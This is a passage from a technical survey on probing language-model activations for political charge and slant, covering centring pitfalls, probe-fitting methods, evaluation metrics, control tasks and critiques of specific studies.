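The negative values are larger when the prompts fall into groups. If the members of each of four groups of five had a cosine of 1 with one another, the average cosine between groups would have to be −1/3, even if the groups were not opposites. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) warned in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* that some brain researchers had interpreted such negative correlations as opposite patterns of brain activity. A negative cosine between "Socialism is" and "Granite is" after centring would likewise not show that GPT-2 represents them as opposites.

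Garrido and colleagues would prefer not to subtract the mean over the conditions in most studies. They accept that a shared part may need removing when all the conditions are extremely similar, as in GPT-2, but they point out that this mean is a poor estimate of the shared part because it includes some of what is specific to each condition. An alternative is to estimate the mean from several hundred other "[Thing] is" prompts. The activations for the 20 test prompts would then not have to add up to zero after the subtraction.

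Centring can also improve a result for the wrong reason. In Robbani's residual stream data, it raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 when all the types of group were pooled. But within the three types that Robbani checked, the correlation fell, for example from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party. Centring had put the types on a common scale without making the groups within any type easier to tell apart. The equivalent check in GPT-2 is to compare political subjects with neutral ones that are equally abstract.

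### What five prompts per group can show

That comparison leaves five prompts on each side. A researcher could test it by shuffling the labels and counting how often a random split separates the prompts as well as the real one does. There are only 126 ways to divide ten prompts into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. After a standard correction for looking at all 12 layers, even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers are similar, but a milder one would still leave little margin. Ten prompts on each side could be split in 92,378 ways, so a perfect result would pass even the strict correction.

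The choice of subjects is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Five words can share something besides their politics, such as an "-ism" ending or being rare. Most prompts were three to five tokens long, as the researcher acknowledges, so GPT-2's position vectors at "is" differed too. Every subject in the concrete group was neutral, and there was no group of concrete but controversial subjects, such as assault rifles, so it is hard to say how much of the division was due to concreteness alone.

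The experiment is good evidence that raw cosines can hide differences between prompts, but weaker evidence about which differences GPT-2 represents. It is very weak evidence against a controversy signal, because the reported grouping comes from the last layer and the signal may appear earlier. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues learned directions in language models, lists a direction at layer 5 of GPT-2 with the automatic label "controversial topics or issues". That label may be too broad, since the direction could respond mainly to words like "controversial" rather than to subjects like socialism. Measuring how strongly the 20 prompts activate the direction would be a quick check.

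Cosine similarity can also miss a signal that is plainly there, because it counts every dimension at once and the largest differences dominate. Imagine four centred activations in which the first number is abstractness and the second is political charge:

- "Socialism is": (5, 1)
- "Arithmetic is": (5, −1)
- "Assault rifles are": (−5, 1)
- "Granite is": (−5, −1)

The activations for socialism and arithmetic have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for socialism and assault rifles have one of −0.92. A table of these similarities would separate abstract subjects from concrete ones but show no sign of politics. Yet the second number in each vector is enough to separate the two politically charged subjects from the two neutral ones without error. To find a direction like that in 768 dimensions, a researcher has to use the labels that mark which subjects are charged.

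## Fitting a linear probe and testing that it means something

With labels, political charge is easy to recover from the four activations above. The charged subjects, socialism at (5, 1) and assault rifles at (−5, 1), average (0, 1). Arithmetic and granite average (0, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 2), which points along political charge alone. Abstractness cancels out because each class contains one abstract subject and one concrete one. Comparing only socialism with granite would have given (10, 2), which is mostly abstractness.

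### Three ways to fit a direction

This subtraction is the simplest linear probe, the difference in means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the texts that have the property and μ₋ is the average of those that don't. A text's score is its projection onto w. The method has no settings to tune. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the subtraction removes whatever the two texts in a matched pair share, so the method suits such pairs well.

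Ridge regression predicts a number, so it suits labels such as DW-NOMINATE scores. After centring the activations and labels, it finds the w that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where hᵢ is the activation for text i and yᵢ its label. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of activations with one row per text and I is the identity matrix. For two classes, researchers can code the labels as 1 and −1.

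The penalty λ discourages large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show its effect by splitting the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. The probe's weight on each component is

covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

for n texts. Suppose one component has a variance of 0.01 and, by accident, a covariance of 0.01 with the label, while another has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1. Without a penalty, the accidental component gets a weight of 1 and the other only 0.1. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.01 and 0.09.

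Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's year of birth, scaling the years so that guessing the average would give a squared error of about 1. The unpenalised probe had an error of 0.05 on its training prompts and 0.38 on a held-out fifth of the data, while a ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. According to the formula, the effect of setting λ = 1 depends on the number of texts and the size of the activations.

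Logistic regression predicts a class and gives a probability:

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Logistic regression chooses w and the constant b to make the correct labels as likely as possible, usually with the same kind of penalty. If a plane can separate the training classes perfectly and there is no penalty, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

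*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a recent example of careful probe fitting. Before fitting the logistic probes, the researchers rescaled every dimension to the same spread so that the penalty applied equally to all of them. They then divided the questions into five parts and used four to choose among eight penalties, so the fifth part, on which they tested the probe, had no influence on it.

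### Measuring how well a probe does

AUC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive text scores higher. If two charged texts score 3.1 and 1.4, and three neutral texts score −0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the charged text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUC needs no threshold, so if a probe's scores all shift upwards by the same amount on a new subject, its accuracy can fall while its AUC stays the same.

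Cohen's d measures how far apart the classes are, in standard deviations:

d = (mean positive score − mean negative score) / standard deviation within a class

If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, a d of 1 gives 0.76, and a d of 2 gives 0.92. Cohen's d is most useful for comparing two probes that both have an AUC of 1, since one may still separate the classes more widely than the other.

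For labels on a scale, most researchers use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the texts by label and by probe score, take the difference D between the two ranks of each text, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

If four outlets have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the probe swaps the middle two, ΣD² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A high rank correlation can come from party alone. In a legislature with two parties of equal size, where every member of one is to the left of every member of the other, a probe that separated the parties but ordered the members within each at random would still have a correlation of about 0.75. Calculating the correlation within each party as well shows whether the probe also captures differences between members of the same party.

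### When the best probe points away from the property

Difference in means can give a very different direction from the other two methods. In a hypothetical example, political charge raises only the first of two numbers, by 1 on average, so the class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, each number has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because formal writing raises both.

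The difference in means is (1, 0). Along it, the classes are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1, so d = 1 and the AUC is 0.76. But the second number is a good guide to how formal a text is, and the probe can subtract most of that effect from the first. The best linear direction is

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a class. Here it is proportional to (1, −0.9). The classes are still 1 apart along it, but the variance is now 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19, and the standard deviation 0.44. This makes d about 2.29 and the AUC 0.95.

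In this example, political charge lies along exactly one dimension, and the probe uses the second number only to cancel noise. A researcher who got 0.76 with one method and 0.95 with the other might wrongly conclude that the model spreads political charge over several dimensions.

Removing the probe's direction and fitting again would reinforce the mistake. After the component along (1, −0.9) is removed, a new probe still reaches an AUC of 0.63, which could be mistaken for evidence of a second political dimension. If the researcher removes (1, 0) instead, nothing is left that a linear probe can use. Better evidence for several dimensions would be that the direction of the difference in means differs between texts about guns and texts about taxes by more than chance would explain.

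Ridge regression gives directions in between. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance between activations and labels. With two classes, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows, this covariance points in the same direction as the difference in means. With equal numbers in both classes, the example gives:

| λ/n | Direction | AUC | AUC on texts where the correlation is −0.9 |
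|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last column shows the risk of relying on noise cancellation. If the two numbers move in opposite directions in a new set of texts, the probe that was best on the old texts becomes the worst on the new ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) accounted for this risk when looking for a direction that separates true from false statements. They used Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) when testing on statements from the training set's own distribution and the plain difference in means when testing on other data sets.

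*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference in means a pattern, following earlier work on brain imaging. The filter is best for reading the property, and the pattern is best for locating it. Multiplying the filter by the covariance table Σ gives the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0).

The filter and the pattern often point in quite different directions in real models. Across the 150 logistic probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine similarity between them was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The filters also changed more with the training data. When the researchers fitted each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar filters typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared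 with 0.99 for the patterns. A logistic probe may therefore be better for classifying texts like those in the training set, but the difference in means seems safer for describing where a property lies or comparing its direction with another.

### Why a perfect score on the training texts means little

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane by label, whichever of two labels each point has, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. This isn't always possible with four points. For example, no line works if two opposite corners of a square have one label and the other two corners have the other.

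The same holds in higher dimensions. Suppose there are n texts with activations of d numbers each. To reproduce the labels exactly, a linear probe needs a w and b for which

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every text i

This is a set of n equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of w and the constant b. Suppose n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, which here means that no point is a weighted average of the others, even if weights can be negative. Then the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss.

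Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts in general position. With twice that many texts, it can still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings. A probe on one attention head uses only 128 numbers, so the 552 politicians in the study by Kim and colleagues are well beyond the point at which a perfect fit is guaranteed.

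Frank demonstrated the problem with the 24 questions on censored Chinese subjects and their controls. Ridge probes with λ = 1 separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. This does not by itself show that the models have a special representation of politically sensitive material, because in Qwen3-8B the same kind of probe also scored 100% on food against technology, science against history, and geography against music. It also scored 100% at every layer from the third onwards when Frank shuffled the labels of the political questions 200 times.

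### Testing on a category the probe has never seen

A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that generalizes to new texts. When Frank repeated the shuffling test and scored the probes on questions held out from training, accuracy fell to about 50%.

The more demanding version leaves out a whole subject. Frank's questions fall into six categories: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID. The probe trained on five of them, with their controls, and then classified the questions and controls in the sixth. After doing this for each category in turn, Frank averaged the six results at each model's best layer:

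| Model | Average accuracy on the held-out category |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-Z1-9B | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% |

The category sizes in the paper don't add up to its stated total of 48 prompts. Frank lists four censored questions and four controls for Tiananmen, two of each for Tibet, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, and one of each for Hong Kong and COVID, which makes 24. The total is probably right, and each category probably has twice as many prompts as listed. With eight Tiananmen prompts, every Tiananmen score would be a multiple of 12.5%, but the reported scores include 94% and 81%, which fit 15 and 13 correct out of 16. An 88% score on Xinjiang fits seven out of eight and is impossible with four prompts. Doubling every category also reproduces the averages in the table.

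If so, the two lowest scores reflect three mistakes in 48 prompts for DeepSeek-R1 and four for GLM-4. Those are too few mistakes to rank the models, but accuracy this high on unseen categories is hard to attribute to luck.

The result means that the censored categories share something the probe can find in the activations. As with the matched parallels, that could simply be the topic of China. The test also doesn't show that the models treat politics differently from other topics. Frank reports only training accuracy for the non-political topics, but a probe trained to tell fruit, bread and cheese from electronics would probably recognise soup as food too.

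Researchers can also test a rival explanation by training a probe on it. Marks and Tegmark worried that their probes might respond to how likely a statement was as text instead of whether it was true, so they trained other probes on likely and unlikely text. These probes could tell true statements from false ones on some data sets, including one where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance where likely statements tended to be false, so likelihood could not explain the success of the truth probes. For political charge, a researcher could train a probe on angry and calm posts about football and test how well it picks out charged political texts.

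### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can succeed on new texts by recognising something it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this using part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only do well by identifying each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

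selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

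Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained layers that had random weights. A linear probe still scored 96.3% on the real tags, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 rather than 31.4. If they had compared only accuracy, training would have seemed to contribute almost nothing.

The term "control task" has since been used more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as assigning random labels to inputs. If every text gets its own random label, held-out accuracy will be at chance whatever the probe memorises. The control is more informative if it keeps a pattern that the probe might exploit. In the 480-text data set sketched earlier, a researcher could give each subject a random label, so that all six texts about background checks are "charged" and all six about asylum rules are "uncharged". If the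 probe trained on four texts per subject and scored well on the other two, it would show that it can recognise subjects, so a high score on a random split of the real data would be weak evidence that it detects charge.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes on activations from partway through a model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To measure this effect, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.84 and the control probes 0.55, so position explains only a small part of the result. A study of political charge could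 shuffle labels among texts of the same length or from the same website.

For numerical labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the share of the control error that the probe eliminates, 1 − (probe error / control error). The control error is averaged over ten shuffles. If a slant probe is off by 0.2 on average and the control probes by 0.5, the value is 0.6.

Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion, and the researchers questioned the assumption that a high score on random tags must be due to the probe alone. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when comparing probes of the same type.

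### Comparing with word counts and non-linear probes

A classifier that only counts words is an important comparison for topical properties, because political texts contain political words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) makes this comparison on the task of sorting descriptions into ten emotions, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A classifier using word counts, with more weight on distinctive words, reached 54.6%. A probe on the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing, reached 54.5%, and the best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6%. About five sixths of the improvement over guessing was available from the words alone. The layer 11 result is still evidence that the model adds something, but reporting only 63.6% against 10% would have greatly exaggerated how much.

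Comparing a linear probe with a small neural network tests whether the property lies along a direction. If the network does much better on held-out texts, the linear probe may be missing part of how the model represents the property. If the two do equally well, a direction is probably enough. Kim and colleagues found hardly any difference for political slant. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that non-linear probes gained only 0.037 in AUC on average when separating correct from incorrect medical answers.

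A small gain like this could come from a non-linear part of the representation or from the network's greater capacity to memorise, so the network needs its own control task. The network should also be compared with a well-tuned ridge or logistic probe. In the example with correlated noise, a neural network would easily beat the difference in means, but the best linear probe does as well as the network could.

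### The cost of picking the best layer

Most studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best result, which is partly luck, as it was for Robbani's best attention head. With 24 texts in each class, a probe that performs at chance has an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The best of 12 independent chance-level probes would average about 0.64, and the best of 1,024, as in a search over attention heads, about 0.77. Layers and heads are not independent, so selecting the best one inflates the AUC by less than these figures suggest.

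The study of medical answers shows how much picking the best layer can raise a probe's AUC by chance. It shuffled the training labels for four models and four styles of writing. The average AUC over all layers was 0.488, slightly below chance. Taking only the best layer for each of the 16 combinations raised the average to about 0.56, and the highest was 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so picking the best layer doesn't explain the result, but a probe with an AUC of 0.6 at its best layer would have been no better than some trained on shuffled labels.

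Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the held-out results, and checked the effect by averaging scores over a band of layers from 40% to 75% of the way through each model. For six of the eight models, the average was within six points of the best layer's score. GLM-4's score fell from 94.8% at its best layer to 78.8% on average, and Phi-4-mini's fell from 99.0% to 83.3%. The higher scores weren't necessarily luck, since a property may be readable only in part of a model, and GLM-4's best layer came before the band and Phi-4-mini's after it. Still, the lower figures are a fairer guide to what a researcher would find without knowing which layer to probe.

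It is cleanest to choose both the layer and the penalty using only the training subjects, then test once on the held-out subjects. If there are too few subjects for that, the researcher can run the shuffled labels through the same search and compare the best real result with the best result from each shuffle. The most accurate layer may not be the best one. In ELMo, a probe on the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate at identifying parts of speech than a probe on the second, but the second layer's probe was 5.4 points more selective.

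### What each test allows a researcher to claim

These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each assumes the probe has passed the ones before it. The example is a probe for political charge.

1. The probe fits its training texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, this supports no claim about the model.
2. It beats shuffled labels on held-out texts, with the layer chosen in advance or the same search applied to both. The researcher can say that the activations contain something that goes with the label, which may be a few words, a subject or a writer's habits.
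3. It also beats word counts and a probe on the token embeddings. The model has then probably combined the words into something more informative about charge than the words themselves.
4. It does much better than controls that keep a known pattern, such as text length or source. That pattern alone cannot explain the result, though others might.
5. It works on subjects left out of training. Charged subjects then share a signal, and confidence in this depends on how many subjects the researcher held out more than on how many texts.
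6. It gives low scores to near misses, such as furious posts about referees and dry notes on Senate procedure. Only now is "political charge" a better name for the signal than "anger" or "politics".
7. Changing the activations along the direction changes the model's text in the expected way, as Frank found for political sensitivity in most of the models tested. This supports the claim that the model uses the direction. In a small model that Emneby and colleagues tested, an unpenalised probe predicted held-out data almost perfectly, but altering its direction had virtually no effect on the output.

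## What probes show about political slant

Most political probes measure slant rather than political charge. A slant probe should give a recipe and a balanced report on abortion similar scores near the middle of its scale, even though only the report is politically charged.

The main experiments differ in whether the model reads politicians' names, politicians' tweets or generated statements. The models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by the standards of current chatbots.

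### Predicting votes from names

Kim and colleagues ran their 552 prompts, one per lawmaker, through three models. For each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, they fitted a ridge regression that predicted the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score from the head's 128 numbers. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained on each half and tested on the other, and averaged the two rank correlations. They set the penalty λ to 1 after trying several values. In Llama 2, the best head's average rank correlation was 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 with λ = 1 and 0.843 with λ = 1,000.

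| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same 32 heads on 400 news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, did about as well as the linear ones, so a direction in the model's activations seems to be enough to capture political slant.

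The correlation of 0.15 for shuffled labels is about what chance would produce in a search this large, and the real scores are far above it. With 276 lawmakers in each half, a useless probe's score would vary by about 0.04 around zero, and the best of 1,024 independent probes would reach about 0.14.

Party accounts for much of these scores, however. A probe that only separated two parties of equal size would score about 0.75. The remaining 0.25 depends on ordering members correctly within each party, so a score of 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 within each party. A probe with that score can tell a centrist Democrat from a left-wing one moderately well.

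Kim and colleagues also checked that the probes couldn't fit just any label. When they replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the lawmakers, the best correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. But the new scores still carry a good deal of information about party. For example, a Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a Republican's score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, so a probe that detected only party could do fairly well.

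### Slant or memory?

Because the prompts contain little besides a name, any political information in the activations must come from what the model learned about the politician in training. That information could be the DW-NOMINATE score itself, the politician's party, or more detailed information about their views.

The test on news outlets makes the first possibility unlikely. Kim and colleagues used the probes they had fitted to lawmakers, without refitting them, to predict the outlets' Ad Fontes ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72 to 0.80, which memorised voting scores can't explain because news outlets have no voting records. But the prompts still consisted of little more than names, so a model trained on many statements that Fox News is conservative could produce these correlations without representing anything about how Fox News writes. The test does show that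 politicians and outlets share a direction, which may correspond to being associated with the American left or right.

That direction works less well outside the United States. For 411 political parties in other countries, the Llama 2 probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, which analyses parties' election programmes. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in Britain, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each national figure is based on only a few parties. The pattern could mean that the direction is specific to politics in English-speaking countries, or that Llama 2 has learned less about parties elsewhere.

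Kim and colleagues also used the probes to measure slant at each token as the models wrote essays on policy issues. These prompts named no politician. In an essay on abortion by Mistral, the reading was liberal where the text defended a woman's right to decide about her own body and conservative where it called abortion the termination of a human life. This is the best evidence that the probes detect more than facts about names, but the examples were selected, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to later work. The essay also introduces the two passages with "pro-choice advocates argue" and "pro-life advocates argue", so the attention head may have been responding to those labels and not to the arguments. Swapping the labels while keeping the arguments in place would show which it was.

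Another useful test would be to describe an invented senator by a few votes or opinions. The name would then carry no political information, so the probe could succeed only if the model had inferred the senator's position from the description.

### Predicting party from tweets

Tam's experiment avoids the problem with names, because the model read what politicians had written. Tam ran the 190,491 congressional tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fitted a logistic probe at each layer to predict the author's party from the activation at the last token. The cross-validated AUC was:

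| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 to the last | 0.92–0.945 |

At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. The paper's headline figure of 0.945 for that layer comes from scoring the whole set of tweets, so 0.935 better estimates performance on new tweets.

Tam takes the low scores in the early layers to mean that those layers capture little beyond surface cues from the words. But by then the model has had few layers in which to move information from the rest of the tweet to the last token. A classifier that counted all the words in each tweet might do much better than the probe at layer 4. The rise in AUC therefore shows when information about party reaches the last token, which may be later than when the model first computes it. Comparing the probe's 0.935 with the score of a classifier based on word counts would show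 how much the model adds to the vocabulary of the tweets.

A bigger concern is that the probe may recognise individual authors. The data set contains about 356 tweets for every seat in Congress, and Tam used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. If the tweets were divided at random, the probe could learn a member's habits from some tweets and recognise them in others. For example, it could label one of Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweets Republican because it had been trained on the previous year's. Testing the probe only on members whose tweets it wasn't trained on, as Kim and colleagues did, would prevent this. The 0.935 score shows that the activations contain a lot of information that correlates with party, but some of it may be about who wrote the tweet.

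The scores are also hard to interpret on other kinds of text. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086. The 84 prompts that Tam used to compare the base and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.169 in the instruction-tuned model, which is more Republican than the average Republican tweet, yet the model's answers were neutral. The prompts were unfinished sentences, which differ from tweets in many ways besides politics, and some of those differences evidently affect the score. Kim and colleagues' probes may have the same problem, since they scored the models' essays as slightly conservative on average, while GPT-4o rated essays from a different set of prompts as liberal. A probe's zero is not necessarily the political centre, so its scores are safer for comparing similar texts than for placing one text on the spectrum.

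### Why asking the model worked less well

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, its answers were right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model represents much more about partisanship than its answers show. In this account, part of the gap comes from the use of different measures, because many tweets have no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy but not the probe's AUC.

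That explanation is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose 36% of each party's tweets have no signal and all get the same middle score, while the probe sorts the rest perfectly. AUC compares pairs of tweets, and a pair is a coin toss only if both tweets lack a signal:

AUC = 1 − 0.36²/2 ≈ 0.935

accuracy = 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82

Tweets without a signal lower the AUC, but by much less than they lower accuracy. The averages and spreads that Tam reports for the two parties imply a similar accuracy, about 84%, if the scores follow bell curves and the parties are equally represented. The fair comparison is therefore between about 83% and 64.4%. Tweets without a signal can't explain this gap of nearly 20 points, because the model and the probe were tested on the same tweets.

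Training may explain much of the rest of the gap. Each probe learned from about 152,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. A probe could learn that a hashtag or phrase goes with one party even if the model had never linked it to a party. The model may also have favoured one answer, for instance by choosing "Democrat" in uncertain cases. A researcher could check for this by calculating an AUC from the relative probabilities the model gives the two answers. Adding a few dozen labelled tweets to the prompt would test the effect of training. Without these tests, the gap is only weak evidence that the model contains knowledge missing from its answers.

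### One direction or several?

The difference in means did much worse than the logistic probe at layer 18, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam infers from this that the model's representation of partisanship is multi-dimensional.

Correlated noise can produce the same gap with only one political dimension, as in the earlier two-number example, so the inference doesn't follow. In that example, if the class averages were 0.8 apart and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.93, the difference in means would have an AUC of 0.71 and the best linear probe 0.94, almost exactly what Tam found. A few very large entries in the activations could also dominate the difference in means. Rescaling every entry to the same spread would test this.

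The gap can be much smaller on other data. On their matched statements, which leave less unrelated variation to cancel out, Hu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 92% for the difference in means and 96% for logistic probes in Llama 3 8B. In the smallest Llama model, the figures were 75% and 93%. Even this larger gap may have little to do with direction, because the logistic probe learned a threshold, while Hu and colleagues used only the sign of the dot product for the difference in means. A direction that ranked every statement correctly would still do badly on that test if all the scores were shifted to one side of zero.

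A probe fitted to a single score can find only one direction, however the model represents politics. The score may also oversimplify legislators' views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research showing that when parties are highly polarised, votes follow the party split. One dimension then fits the votes well even if legislators disagree on several separate issues. Kim and colleagues' good results with one vote score therefore don't rule out several political dimensions in the model.

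Hu and colleagues looked directly for separate dimensions by fitting a probe for each of four axes (economic, diplomatic, civil and social) in eight models. In Llama 3 8B, the best accuracy was 99% on economic and diplomatic statements, 97% on social ones and 92% on civil ones. The civil probe was the least accurate in all eight models. The labels may partly explain this, because the civil category includes guns, which are hard to place between liberty and authority.

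High accuracy on all four doesn't show that the model represents them separately, so Hu and colleagues compared the directions. They got the cosine of 0.85 between economic equality and authority at layer 8 by taking the main direction of variation among the differences between paired statements. This was the least accurate of their three methods, averaging 84% in this model, and the main variation between two statements could be non-political.

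By layer 28, the cosine between the two directions was −0.17. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so these two are largely distinct but probably related. One would expect a small negative cosine if both contained a little of a common left-right direction.

Hu and colleagues also tested the probes on new statements based on the 8values political quiz and on bias-rating material from AllSides. The four separate probes stayed accurate while a single left-right probe got worse, which favours separate dimensions. However, the new texts were not wholly independent, because the researchers had also used 8values to choose the keywords for their training statements. Also, in one version of the test, they applied each probe to statements from all four areas. If an economic probe can also sort statements about religion, the areas must have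 something in common.

Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that much of slant is shared between topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models further training on either left-wing or right-wing answers about one topic at a time. They looked for neurons (single units in the MLPs) whose activity differed most between the left-wing and right-wing versions. About 4.35% of all neurons passed the threshold for all six topics, including crime and science, while about 0.65% were specific to a topic. Some of the shared neurons could respond to style, since partisan answers may share a tone as well as a position. Still, this much overlap would be surprising if the models treated each topic separately.

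*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) plots activations from Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for texts on globalisation and on the economy. Within each issue, left, centre and right texts fall roughly in order along one main direction. The plots don't show whether the directions for the two issues are parallel.

The idea that ideology takes up several dimensions predates these studies. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, without left or right labels. For each of 1,000 political terms a year, such as "abortion", the researchers averaged BERT's representations over the comments in each political Reddit forum. They then trained a network to predict from these averages which forums shared users, with a penalty for each dimension it used. Depending on the year,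 between 6 and 19 dimensions predicted the links almost as well as all 768, with an average AUC of 0.692 compared with 0.698. The exact count is doubtful because it rose from 6 in 2017 to 19 in 2018 and fell back to 6 in 2019. Forums can also share users for reasons other than left-right politics.

Probing for political slant may not require an axis in countries with many parties. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) fits a separate probe for each party, so each party has its own direction. For less polarised countries, Kim and colleagues similarly suggest describing each position as a mixture of several extreme ones.

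The evidence so far fits a shared left-right direction with further directions for particular issues. Holding out a whole topic from training would test this. If a slant probe trained on every topic except taxes did nearly as well on text about taxes as a probe trained on such text, the shared direction would account for most of the performance on that topic.

### Where the signal appears

The studies seem to disagree about which layers matter. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) probed the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. Their most accurate head (0.90) was at layer 30 of 32, much later than Kim and colleagues' best head in Llama 2. The probes used only English texts, so this result doesn't show how accurate they would be in other languages. The multilingual parts of the study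 were a questionnaire in 14 languages and a steering experiment, in which directions from English texts also shifted answers in four other languages.

| Study | What the model processed | Where recorded | Where the signal was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | politicians' names | attention heads | best at layer 15 (Llama 2), 16 (Mistral) and 24 (Vicuna) |
| Tam | politicians' tweets | residual stream | from layer 14, highest at the last layer |
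| Gurgurov and colleagues | liberal and conservative texts | attention heads | best at layer 30; also 11, 13 and 26–31 |
| Hu and colleagues | generated statements | residual stream | from the middle layers on |
| Zhang and colleagues | answers after political training | MLP neurons | mostly the top layers |

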